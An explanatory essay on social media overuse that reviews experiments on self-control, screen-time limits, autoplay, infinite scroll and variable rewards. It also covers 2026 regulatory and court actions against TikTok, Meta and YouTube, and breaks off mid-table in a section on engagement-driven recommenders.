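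People who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move someone from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The effect of leaving Instagram was 0.041, which was not significant after adjusting for the many outcomes tested. The largest gain, 0.111, was among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. This experiment is the best evidence, and its Facebook estimate is about half the average improvement of 0.11 found in seven earlier, smaller experiments.

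These results show how people feel when they leave one platform and mostly use others instead, but not how much of their original use was impulsive. Someone could plan and enjoy all their time on Facebook and still feel calmer without it before an election.

### What people would pay

People often ask for a lot of money to give up social media, though they might be expected to put a low price on it if using it were mostly a failure of self-control. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users in the experiment valued four weeks of access at $55 on average, but the same users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for four weeks for everyone on their campus, including themselves.

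When asked why they used a product they wished would disappear, students most often cited fear of missing out. This is a different explanation from present bias. A student who joins TikTok because everyone else is there may be choosing well, given what the others do, and still resent it. Surveys that ask whether people spend too much time on social media could pick up both problems.

The time limits better separate self-control problems from fear of missing out. Someone who fears missing out has no reason to restrict their own use while their friends carry on, so this fear should make the limits less popular. The 22-minute effect is therefore hard to explain without self-control problems. The two can also reinforce each other, because each person's overuse gives their friends more reason to be online. The 31 percent estimate leaves out this feedback.

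Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, notes that people would demand far more to stop using platforms than they would pay to use them, and suggests that many may think they are wasting their time. He may be right, but the gap alone is weak evidence, because people also ask more for a coffee mug they own than they would pay to buy it.

### Binge-watching and smartphones

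People also spend more time than they planned on media other than social media. Renjie Bao of Princeton studied an American platform for short dramas, which viewers watch in episodes of about a minute. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), paying users watched 82.1 percent more than they intended, so about 45 percent of their viewing was unplanned.

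Bao inferred how much people planned to watch from how they topped up their accounts, where the price per unit depends on the size of the top-up. If larger top-ups are cheaper per episode, a viewer who buys one small top-up after another presumably didn't plan to watch so much. However, some viewers may choose small top-ups to limit their watching, like the shoppers who buy small packets of snacks. Others may buy small top-ups because they don't know whether they will like a drama until they have seen a few episodes.

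Bao estimates that temptation lasts about 11 minutes, which is shorter than a whole drama but longer than a single episode. A short drama requires a decision every minute, nearly always while the viewer is still tempted by the last episode, whereas a two-hour film requires only one. The 82 percent figure applies to paying users of a service built on this format, so it should not be applied to television in general. The effect is far larger than the one in the DVD rental records, where customers had to wait for the post.

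*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports that blocking internet access on people's phones improved their attention, mental health and well-being. The trial had 467 participants, and even those who complied only partly showed some improvement, according to Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025). But only 57 percent of participants installed the blocking app and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Those who dropped out might have lacked self-control, or they might have found that they needed maps and email. The trial shows that less mobile internet can help people, but not how much of their use they would have chosen in advance.

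### Volunteers, regret and the pandemic

The people in these experiments aren't typical. Allcott and colleagues showed their 2020 advertisements to about 3.3 million people and recruited 1,933 participants, 67 percent of whom had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of American adults. Weighting the sample to match the population more closely raised the estimated effect of self-control problems, but weights can't correct for unmeasured traits. For example, people who volunteer for a study may be unusually willing to try new software. But the researchers also excluded anyone who already used an app to limit their phone use, about 5 percent of the initial sample, and these people presumably had more trouble with self-control than most. In the deactivation experiment, fewer than 1 percent of the people invited took part, and everyone had to be willing to leave the platforms for $25 a week,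 which excluded the users who valued them most.

Reported regret is also suspect, because people may think they ought to want less screen time. Before the treatments, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly all the rest said they used them too much, and would ideally have cut their use by 34 percent on average. The average desired cut across all participants was about 20 percent, close to the 16 percent that the limits achieved, although the survey question covered the whole phone and not just six apps. The agreement makes the survey answers more credible, because people had to live with their limits for weeks and had nothing to gain by pretending.

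A further problem is that the experiment ran from March to July 2020, when 88 percent of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use. But participants gave similar answers about their ideal use for 2019 and 2020, and the effect of the limits changed little as the pandemic developed. Changes since then may matter more, because the six apps didn't include TikTok and short video has grown greatly. If Bao's results for short dramas carry over to short-video feeds, the share of impulsive use could be higher today than it was in 2020. The experiment also included nobody under 18.

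Newer trials may help with some of this. CSMaP's *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a two-week experiment planned for more than 8,000 people in 23 countries, with data collection through 2026. Nonrandomized studies are less useful. In a one-week break described by The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025), participants spent slightly more time on their phones, and because they weren't randomly assigned, their improved mental health could have other causes.

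### Why large overuse can go with small harm

People feel only slightly better when they cut back on social media, even if a third of their use is a mistake, partly because most of the mistaken minutes are minor mistakes. In the model, the first unplanned minute is almost worth having, and the last falls short of being worthwhile by $1.09 an hour. The average shortfall is half of that, so 24 minutes of daily overuse costs about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the average of $4.20 that participants were willing to give up to keep the limit feature for three weeks.

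Scaled up to 254 million American users, the loss comes to about $20 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that single platforms give American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. On these numbers, most users are better off with social media than without it, but would be better off still if they used it less.

The earlier session model implies a larger loss than the dollar estimate, because it treats every item in the overrun as worthless. The true loss might lie between the two. The dollar estimate assumes that long-run use does no direct harm or good beyond its effect on demand, and the experiment was too short to check this.

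Quitting social media alone also differs from quitting when everyone else does. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that a teenager who gives up social media for three weeks still has friends who use it, and may keep habits of comparison formed over years. The trial measures the effect of quitting briefly and alone, while critics of social media worry about the effect of a whole generation joining. A small effect in the trial is compatible with either a large or a small effect of mass adoption, and Felton doesn't claim to know which is true. He recommends trials that randomize whole groups, such as schools, so that friends cut back at the same time.

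## What does demand for screen-time limits show?

The estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use starts from how much people cut back when they could set limits for themselves. Economists often reason from the simpler fact that people want such limits at all. A limit only takes options away, so anyone who asks for one seems to admit they would misuse those options. This argument has four premises.

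1. People who will choose well later can't gain by losing an option.
2. They will therefore give up nothing to have it removed.
3. So people who do give something up must expect to choose badly.
4. They are right to expect this.

If all four hold, everyone who pays for a limit has a self-control problem. But any of them can fail, and even when all four hold, many people with self-control problems will never ask for a limit.

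Losing an option can help someone who chooses well if other people are involved. A person whose phone locks at ten has an excuse to leave a group chat, and a teenager might set a limit to reassure a parent. *Why don’t present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson 2015) therefore counts only "pure" restrictions as commitment, meaning those that bring no other advantage. Losing an option also helps Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, who would resist the hamburger but would rather not see it. Her self-control problem does not change what she eats.

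Good choosers don't mind a free limit that they will never reach, and they might accept one out of curiosity or to please a researcher. Accepting a limit is therefore informative only if it costs money.

### The most a user would pay

Suppose three people use the same app every evening. When they open it, the app is worth $4 an hour more to them than whatever else they could be doing, and this falls steadily by $2 for each hour of use. On reflection, all three would like to stop after two hours. But while they scroll, carrying on seems worth $1 an hour more than it is, so they stop after two and a half. The last half hour is worth an average of −50 cents an hour, so it costs each of them 25 cents an evening, or $1.75 a week.

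They differ only in how much of this they foresee.

| User | Expected overuse per evening | Actual overuse per evening | Most they would pay for a two-hour limit, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | $1.75 |
| Partly naive | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | $0.44 |
| Fully naive | none | 30 minutes | nothing |

The limit would benefit all three users equally. The partly naive user foresees half the overuse and expects each extra hour to do half the harm it actually does, so they will pay only a quarter of what a user with full foresight would pay. Willingness to pay therefore falls faster than foresight.

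The participants in *Digital Addiction* foresaw about three quarters of their temptation. By the same arithmetic, they should have valued the limits at about 56 percent of their loss from overuse, or $2.60 for three weeks, but they were willing to give up $4.20. Either temptation was stronger than the main estimate, or some participants wanted the limits for other reasons.

### Why so few people pay for restrictions

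Even the sophisticated user might refuse the limit. Suppose that on one evening in ten something important happens and they would rightly want four hours on the app. A strict two-hour limit would cost them $4 that evening, or 40 cents a day on average. It saves only 25 cents a day, so they would refuse it even if it were free, and their refusal would look the same as the naive user's.

Laibson showed that this problem is common, using a model of a chore that takes about an hour. The effort costs the person between nothing and $40, depending on the day, and each day of delay costs $5. The person has a β of 0.7 and knows it. A binding promise to do the chore on the first day costs $20 on average, because they have to do it however busy they are. Without the promise, they wait for a day when the effort costs less than about $15, and the total cost averages about $16. Someone with no present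 bias would average $15. Present bias therefore costs this person about $1, and the promise would cost them about $4 more than waiting does.

In Laibson's other cases the deadline is worth having, but in nearly all of them a $5 setup charge would outweigh its benefit. Partial naivety reduces demand further. Laibson concludes that present-biased people will often refuse to commit themselves, though they may adopt tools that are free or nearly free.

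Screen time is one of the few areas where people buy or use restrictions that behavioural economists did not help create. In a lecture, Laibson (2018) listed web-blocking software first among common pure commitments, followed by deleting a distracting app from an iPad and, with a question mark, buying a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon.

Xu et al. (2022) cite a study of 114 smartphone users in which 64 percent felt they overused their phones and 60 percent wanted to change their habits. Yet only about 5 percent of the initial sample in *Digital Addiction* already used an app to limit their phone use, whereas 89 percent of those offered the study's own tool used it, as Allcott and colleagues report in their policy brief. Take-up therefore depends heavily on what researchers offer and how they offer it.

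Some people may also be right to refuse limits. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Impact of limiting time spent on social media* summarizes a study of students in which researchers told highly active users to cut back, and those users reported more loneliness and anxiety and lower self-esteem.

### Paying to go to the gym less

For the reasons given so far, demand for limits understates present bias. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) found in *Who Chooses Commitment?* that demand for commitment can also overstate it. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Choosing the conditional payment can't earn anyone more money, so it should appeal only to people who want to push themselves to go.

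| Visits required | Share who chose the conditional $80 | Estimated average loss to those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 | 64% | $7.91 |
| At least 12 | 49% | $18.69 |
| At least 16 | 32% | $10.51 |

The researchers then offered the same people contracts that paid $80 only if they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted. Carrera and colleagues report in a later abstract that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. It is hard to think of a self-control problem that would make someone want both contracts. The researchers ruled out that people had misread the question or stopped paying attention.

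Their explanation is that some people misjudge what a contract is worth, and others like saying yes or assume that a researcher's offer must be a good one. Even random mistakes raise take-up if few people want the contract. Suppose 5 percent want it and one choice in ten is a mistake. Then 4.5 percent of people choose it correctly, 9.5 percent choose it by mistake, and take-up is 14 percent, almost three times true demand.

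Carrera and colleagues compared this with a second measure, which they call the behaviour change premium. Someone who expects to visit the gym eight times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If they would pay $10 for it, the additional $2 is the premium, the amount they would pay to get themselves to go more often. People may name an amount that is too high or too low, so their errors tend to cancel out. On average, participants valued an additional visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00, evidence that they were at least partly aware of their self-control problems. But people with a high premium were no more likely to take the contracts.

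Making people more aware of their own lapses reduced take-up. The researchers told a random group how often they had gone to the gym and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. The group then expected to go less and showed a higher premium, but took fewer contracts to go more. That makes sense, since someone who expects to miss the target also expects to lose the $80.

The contracts did change behaviour. People randomly assigned the $80 incentive for 12 visits made 3.5 more visits than they otherwise would have. But the researchers' model implies that people who took the contracts were worse off on average, because many missed their targets and others put off their visits and then crammed them in at the end. In *When Commitment Fails*, John found a similar pattern in a savings experiment where clients set their own penalties for not saving. About 55 percent defaulted, probably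 because they had chosen penalties too weak to hold them to the plan. The clients who best understood their own present bias were the least likely to sign up.

The gym results don't carry over directly to phones. Nobody loses $80 by going over a screen-time limit, and a user can loosen a bad limit the next day. Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why Carrera and colleagues' objections apply less to the screen-time experiment. People kept choosing their limits for 12 weeks, instead of answering once about an unfamiliar contract. The amounts they would pay for an incentive to use their phones less, a measure like the behaviour change premium, implied even larger self-control problems than the limits did. And people who used the limits more scored higher on other measures of self-control problems, which was not true in the gym study.

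### Hoong's experiment on soft limits

A commitment is hard if breaking it brings a material penalty and soft if the only penalty is psychological. Most screen-time limits on phones are soft because the user can dismiss them with a tap.

Hoong (2021) tested a soft limit on American smartphone users. According to de Haan (2022), in *A randomized experiment to test the effect of a soft commitment device*, Hoong asked participants how much they would ideally use their phones and how much they expected to, then compared both answers with their actual use. Participants used their phones more than they expected or wanted to. Hoong then encouraged people to install an app that limits phone use. This significantly reduced screen time among those who overused their phones, but a gap between ideal and actual use remained.

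Comparing people's ideal, expected and actual use is more informative than looking at take-up. The gap between ideal and expected use shows how much of the problem people foresee, and the gap between expected and actual use shows how much they don't. Take-up reflects only the foreseen part. Hoong's participants also adopted the app because someone encouraged them to, so their adoption is weak evidence of what they would have done unprompted. The fall in their use is more informative than their adoption.

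It is less clear why soft limits work at all, since a person who can't resist another video should also be unable to resist the button that allows it. Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues (2024) studied 1,527 people, chosen to resemble a large gambling company's clients, in an online game about risk-taking. Asking them to set a limit reduced the risks they took even when the limit turned out not to bind, and hard limits reduced risk only slightly further. Naming a number may itself help, perhaps because it makes people think about their plans. In that case, someone might want a limit as a reminder, without expecting to give in to temptation. *Conquering the inner couch potato*, which used laboratory tasks involving effort and waiting, supports a similar explanation. Its computer models fitted people's decisions to commit themselves better as attempts to raise their motivation than as protection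 against failures of willpower.

Psychological penalties often fail to hold people to their plans. In *Soft commitment*, Anderberg, Cerrone and Chevalier (2018) found substantial demand for non-binding commitments among university students, who very often failed to keep them. De Haan had young people in the Netherlands write down what they would rather do than look at a screen. They expected to use their phones less afterwards, but the exercise had no significant effect on their use.

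### Built-in tools

TikTok's own time limits may increase use. Nesi, in *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin (2023). In one, nearly 300 adults used TikTok as usual for two days, then for two days with a limit they chose in the app. The most popular choice was 60 minutes a day, although most participants had been using TikTok for much less than that. Only the 29 percent who chose the lowest option, 40 minutes, cut their use. They may have been keener to cut down, and the experiment had no comparison group without limits.

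The controlled experiments are better evidence. More than 3,000 adults had five or six minutes to divide between something fun, such as browsing Pinterest, and dull work for pay. Setting a limit on the fun activity usually left the time people spent on it unchanged or increased it, even though the extra time cost them money. But people randomly assigned to choose a very low limit, between 10 and 40 seconds, spent less time on the fun activity than people with no limit.

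Silverman and colleagues think people treat a limit as an allowance and feel free to use it up. In one experiment, 51 percent of people believed their limits were reducing the time they spent, and only 8 percent correctly said the limits were increasing it. So people can ask for a limit because they correctly foresee a lapse and still choose one that increases the time they spend. These results probably differ from those in *Digital Addiction* because these limits were pop-up reminders in sessions lasting minutes, whereas the guided limits in *Digital Addiction* blocked the app.

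Allcott and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require platforms to prompt users about limits, or to set default limits that users can change. The level of the default matters. Nesi points out that TikTok's 60-minute default for younger users may backfire for anyone who would have used the app for less time. Defaults also change take-up. In *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 36 percent of pupils enrolled in a commitment scheme when they had to opt in and 53 percent when they had to opt out. Enrolling did not change their behaviour in either case.

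Showing people their screen time is even weaker than a soft limit. Zimmermann's *Your screen time app is keeping track* followed 242 people and found that tracking made them more aware of their use but was less likely to reduce it.

Recent studies of goals and incentives are mixed:

- **Choosing a goal.** Sachdeva and colleagues (2026) followed 149 volunteers for 35 days, as ScienceAlert reported. Those who chose their own goal for reducing screen time ended up about 16 minutes a day below their starting level, those with an assigned goal about 11 minutes below, and the control group 2 minutes above. Having a goal seems to have helped, but a five-minute advantage for choosing it is small for groups of around 50.
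- **Cutting back on TikTok.** The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) describes research in which attempts to reduce use often raised it, and warns that less sceptical users are especially vulnerable. The university's researcher suggests that limits people impose on themselves may work better than those an app promotes.
- **Keeping to a limit.** In studies of young adults that the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes, so few participants kept to their limits that the researchers couldn't tell what a real reduction would do.
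- **Rewards for staying off the phone.** Education Research Report's *Incentives Against Phone Use in the Classroom* (2025) covers a university experiment with an app that rewards students for leaving their phones alone in class. Focus and attendance improved, but students spent less time studying outside class, and the improvement in their grades was too small to distinguish from chance. Students could want this app just for the rewards, so its popularity would say little about their self-control.

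### From the people who ask to everyone else

If people keep strict limits for months, say they want to use their phones less, and would pay for an incentive to do so, they almost certainly have a self-control problem. Mistakes, curiosity and politeness don't explain all three. Take-up of limits can therefore show that some users have the problem and know it.

The share of users who set screen-time limits can't establish how many overuse a platform, so a platform could use it to defend a low or a high estimate. Suppose 14 percent of users turn on a limit. If one in ten choices, whether to set a limit or not, is a mistake, only 5 percent of users wanted one. If nobody made a mistake but only one in five people who overuse the platform wants a limit, 70 percent of users overuse it.

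The number of people who set limits also doesn't show how much time they lose to self-control problems, because someone who loses ten minutes a day may set the same limit as someone who loses two hours. Measuring that time requires a randomized experiment like the one in *Digital Addiction*. Platforms could run one with their own tools, on far more people and for far longer than that study's 12 weeks.

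## How do autoplay, infinite scroll and variable rewards affect use?

Users can set their own screen-time limits, but platforms decide how many barriers to continued use exist by default. Critics blame three platform designs for long sessions. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Infinite scroll loads new posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the page. Variable rewards are likes, messages and good posts that arrive unpredictably, so any check of the app might turn up one.

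### Making it easier to continue than to stop

When a Netflix episode reaches its credits, a button for the next one appears. By default, the next episode starts after five seconds if the viewer does nothing. With autoplay off, it starts only when the viewer presses the button. Autoplay therefore requires viewers to act to stop watching rather than to continue. The setting matters most to people who are tired, absorbed or undecided, because viewers who know what they want can get it either way.

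Infinite scroll removes what researchers call stopping cues, signals that it may be time to do something else. The bottom of a page is a stopping cue because the reader has to ask for the next page. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) point out that a swipe on TikTok could count as a form of active consent, since the user has to move a finger. But the user makes the same small movement every time, and nothing in the feed marks a good point to leave.

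In the session model, Kleinberg and colleagues represent autoplay as an increase in moreishness, p, because the reflective system regains control less often. In the feed used earlier, where q = 0.5, v = 3 and W = 1, raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the user's utility from 3 to 1. Autoplay is also convenient, which could raise v, the value of each wanted item. To offset the loss, v would have to rise by 1, or a third. If autoplay raised p only from 0.1 to 0.2, an increase of 0.07 would be enough. Autoplay can therefore benefit users on one platform and harm them on another.

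Page ends, by contrast, shorten overruns. Suppose the feed with p = 0.8, whose users gain nothing on average, is divided into pages of five items, and each page end returns control to the reflective system and can be passed without losing utility. The average overrun then falls from four items to about two, and utility rises from 0 to about 2. Removing the page ends would lengthen sessions from four items to six, which the platform would probably count as a success.

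Some platforms let users add break reminders to their feeds. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and a high span. The span is high because a reminder rarely satisfies the user's wish for videos. Suppose one item in five is a break that takes as long as a video, has no value or moreishness, and never ends the user's interest in videos.

| Moreishness p of the videos | Utility without breaks | Utility with breaks |
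|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.7 |

Breaks help in this example only if p is above about 0.58. Below that, they mostly interrupt people who were happy to continue.

Kleinberg and his co-authors add that a platform can track how many users turn on break reminders. If that number rises as the platform optimizes for engagement, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off. The number at any one time is hard to interpret, partly because some users turn reminders on out of curiosity or by mistake. A rise is more informative because curiosity and mistakes should stay about as common if the tool doesn't change.

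Videos embedded in other websites and apps bypass the reflective system earlier, because the user comes across them without deciding to visit the platform. The option to stay away therefore no longer keeps the user's utility from falling below zero.

### How many suggestions to show

With autoplay off, YouTube shows a set of suggested videos and waits for the viewer to choose. Kleinberg and his co-authors extend their model to this case. After each video, the user sees previews of d others and looks through them in random order. Each preview has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive system, which immediately takes the first one that does. If none does, the reflective system picks the most valuable video or leaves. Having to choose breaks the pull of the video that just ended, so the danger now comes from the previews. The chance that at least one of them triggers the impulsive system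 is

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

which grows quickly with d. A wider menu gives the reflective system better options but makes it less likely to be the one choosing.

Suppose each video is worth either 1 or 4 to the reflective system, with equal probability, and let p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and W = 1.

| Suggestions d | Chance of an impulsive choice | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
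| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 47% | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 77% | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 79% | 0 | 0 |

Three suggestions are best for the user. With three, there is a seven-in-eight chance that at least one is worth 4, so further suggestions mostly add temptation. Sessions get longer as the number of suggestions rises to 14, but at 15 the user stops visiting. A platform that chose the number by testing session length would therefore settle on 14.

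The engagement-maximizing menu is usually too wide for this reason, but it can also be too narrow. In the paper's counterexample, a user wants exactly one video and has an outside option worth 1. Half the videos are worth 1.05 and half 1.011, and each preview has a 1 percent chance of triggering the impulsive system. With one suggestion, the user always watches it, and sessions average 1.01 videos. With two, the risk of being drawn into another video afterwards about doubles, so a video worth 1.011 is no longer worth starting. If both suggestions are worth 1.011, which happens a quarter of the time, the reflective system leaves at once.

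When the platform offers two suggestions instead of one, sessions shrink to 0.77 videos on average, but utility rises slightly, from 0.0204 to 0.0220, because the user more often finds a better video. A platform that maximized engagement would therefore offer only one, even though two would be better for the user. The example depends on videos that are barely worth watching, so it gives little reason to worry that real menus are too short.

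YouTube with autoplay on poses two risks. The next video starts without the user choosing it, which keeps the impulsive system active, and the surrounding thumbnails can reactivate that system if it lapses.

### Switching off autoplay on Netflix

Schaffner and colleagues tested the effect of autoplay on 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 38 people to turn autoplay off and 38 to keep it on for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and shared them with the researchers, who could compare each person's viewing during the study with the previous six months.

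People without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. They took about 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions didn't change, so they apparently didn't make up for shorter sessions by coming back sooner. In a summary from the University of Chicago, Schaffner attributes the result to friction, saying that platforms like Netflix try to give people few opportunities to turn away from what they are passively doing.

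The session model predicts this if autoplay raises p. But sessions would also get shorter if having to press a button annoyed people who wanted another episode. Watching less is a gain only if the lost minutes were unwanted, and the participants didn't clearly think they were. Before the study, they generally felt in control of their time on Netflix and were split on whether the drawbacks of autoplay outweighed its benefits. They might have felt differently had they known that autoplay was adding 21 minutes to their day.

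The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 38 people. Participants had changed the setting themselves, so they may have guessed what the researchers expected. They watched alone only about half the time, so other viewers often had a say in whether to continue. The study also excluded anyone who had turned autoplay off before, and those are probably the people it bothers most. Netflix's records don't show whether people spent the 21 minutes asleep or on other apps, where much of the time saved by screen-time limits went.

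Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a default affects how long people watch, because participants could still play every episode with one press and nobody paid them to watch less.

### Adding friction to feeds

Researchers have tried to put stopping points back into feeds. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) describes earlier studies in which prompts to people who were scrolling too fast made them feel more in control, and short delays when opening an app led to more intentional use over time. But feeling in control is a weak measure of success, since the Netflix viewers felt in control with autoplay on.

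*Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025) reports that interventions against infinite scrolling have worked at first, but that users become desensitized to them because the interventions ignore what the user is doing at the time. Its own study followed 72 people for seven days to see how context affects whether users respond to an interruption or resent it. Resentment matters because users can uninstall a tool they find patronizing.

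*Can't Stop* (2026) studies short-video app interventions that gradually get harder to ignore the longer someone scrolls. It describes the difficulty as finding the right amount of friction, since users easily ignore too little and abandon the tool if there is too much.

In the session model, the effect of friction that increases with time depends on the feed. The moreish feed (q = 0.5, p = 0.75) and the long-span feed (q = 0.75, p = 0.5) have identical session lengths. In the moreish feed, only 14 percent of the users who reach the fifth item still want it, and only 2 percent of those who reach the tenth. In the long-span feed, the figures are 71 and 67 percent. The friction would therefore fall almost entirely on unwanted viewing in the moreish feed, but mostly on people enjoying themselves in the long-span feed. This makes time spent scrolling a good trigger for an interruption only on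 a platform that already knows its content is moreish.

### Is a feed like a slot machine?

Slot machines pay out at unpredictable intervals, so any play might win. One argument about social media is that likes and good posts work the same way. If new messages arrived only on the hour, users would have no reason to check at ten past. Because messages can arrive at any moment, every check has some chance of a reward, even if the last one found nothing.

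Variable rewards don't fit neatly into the session model, in which the reflective system gets a chance to leave whenever an item fails to appeal to the impulsive system. The slot-machine argument is that people carry on after a dull item because the next one might be better. If so, even a feed of mostly dull posts could be hard to put down, and its moreishness would depend on the whole pattern of rewards instead of on each post separately.

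In the best-known test, *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) treated posting a picture like an animal pressing a lever for food in a Skinner box. In their model, a person decides how long to wait between posts by weighing the effort of posting again quickly against the likes missed by waiting. When recent posts have earned many likes, waiting means missing more of them, so the person should post again sooner.

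"A computational reward learning account of social media engagement" fitted a model in which likes act as rewards to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of them used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The model described about 70 percent of the Instagram users better than one in which likes have no effect. Instagram users waited about 18 percent less time between posts, a reduction of roughly eight hours, when their estimated recent rewards were high. On the forums, the reduction was 8 to 18 percent.

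Records like these can mislead, because someone having an exciting month may both post more often and earn more likes. So Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people spent 25 minutes on a simulated platform where they could post memes whenever they wanted. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People took 10.9 percent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

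The experiment shows that likes affect how often people post, at least over 25 minutes. It doesn't test the slot-machine argument's distinctive claim that unpredictability keeps people going. The number of likes was random in both halves and varied over equally wide ranges, so only the average changed. To test unpredictability, researchers would have to keep the average the same and change how predictably the likes arrive.

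Learning from rewards is also different from being unable to stop. The person in the model weighs costs and benefits to get the most likes for their effort, as someone with perfect self-control would if they enjoyed likes. Lindström and colleagues say their data don't directly address whether heavy social media use is addictive.

Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, address that question more directly by adding habit. In their model, part of a person's posting rate responds to likes, and part repeats the person's recent behavior regardless of likes. They fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users, setting aside a sample of 1,558 to check their conclusions. The model combining reward learning and habit fitted best, and it outperformed the model by Lindström and colleagues.

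People who posted more often relied more on habit, as critics of social media would expect, but the link was weak. The weight on habit accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in how often people posted, and a second sign of habit, how slowly a person's posting rate changes, accounted for about 6 percent. Neither was related to how happy people said they were. The users had volunteered their Twitter names on a website about happiness, and they posted about once every two days on average, far less often than a slot machine player pulls the lever. The study covers posting, whereas most complaints about feeds concern scrolling. Turner and colleagues suggest that their model could be applied to scrolling in future.

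The slot-machine comparison is therefore partly right. Social rewards influence people's behaviour, and some of that behaviour persists out of habit when the rewards change. The claim that platforms hold people's attention because their rewards are unpredictable is plausible but untested in these studies. The evidence for autoplay's effect is better, although the only experiment on it covered here was small.

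### Regulators and courts

Schaffner and colleagues mention two bills in the US Congress: the SMART Act of 2019, which would have banned autoplay on social media, and the DETOUR Act, which would have banned it for children. In 2026, regulators in Europe and a jury in California considered similar complaints.

On February 6, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" users with new content and could push them into "autopilot mode", a description that resembles the impulsive system. The Commission suggested that TikTok change its app's design or risk a fine of up to 6 percent of the worldwide turnover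 of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for $186 billion in revenue in 2025, so the fine could reach about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

The Commission's finding on TikTok goes further than the experiments do. The Netflix study supports the general idea that people consume more when a design removes decisions, but it tested a different feature on a different kind of service. However, the Commission has to judge whether TikTok dealt properly with a risk, which doesn't require an estimate of how many minutes of scrolling are unwanted. The Commission also issued preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook in July.

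In March, a Los Angeles jury in K.G.M. v. Meta found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury determined that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

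Meta and YouTube asked for a new trial or for the judge to set the verdict aside (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused on June 9 (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and WRKO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported that YouTube was appealing too. Even if the verdict stands, it concerns harm to one person, and a jury can find that a design contributed to that harm without deciding how the design affects most users.

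The European Commission announced a second preliminary finding against TikTok on November 6, this time about its recommender. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believed it was the first enforcement action anywhere against the engagement-based recommendation system of a major platform. One official said that the investigation was "addressing a business model". TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and contest the finding.

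The Commission reasons that the more someone interacts with a type of content, for example by watching or liking videos, the more of it TikTok's feed recommends (The Brussels Times, *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*, 2026). That can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission said that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but that the company had not analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place. Page ends and breaks would give someone watching these videos more chances to leave, but each sad video they watched would still lead the feed to recommend more.

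## How does a recommender learn to exploit temptation?

A recommender can fill a feed with sad videos without anyone at the company wanting that. If it shows people different things, measures how long they stay, and keeps whatever makes them stay longer, it can find their weak points by trial and error. It finds more of them if it learns about each user separately, plans far ahead, or gives creators a reason to supply what it promotes.

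### Trial and error

Suppose a platform improves its feed through a series of A/B tests and sees only session lengths. Each test compares the current feed with two variants, one with a slightly longer span and one that is slightly more moreish. The platform begins with the earlier feed, where v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and p starts at 0.6.

| Feed | Session length | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
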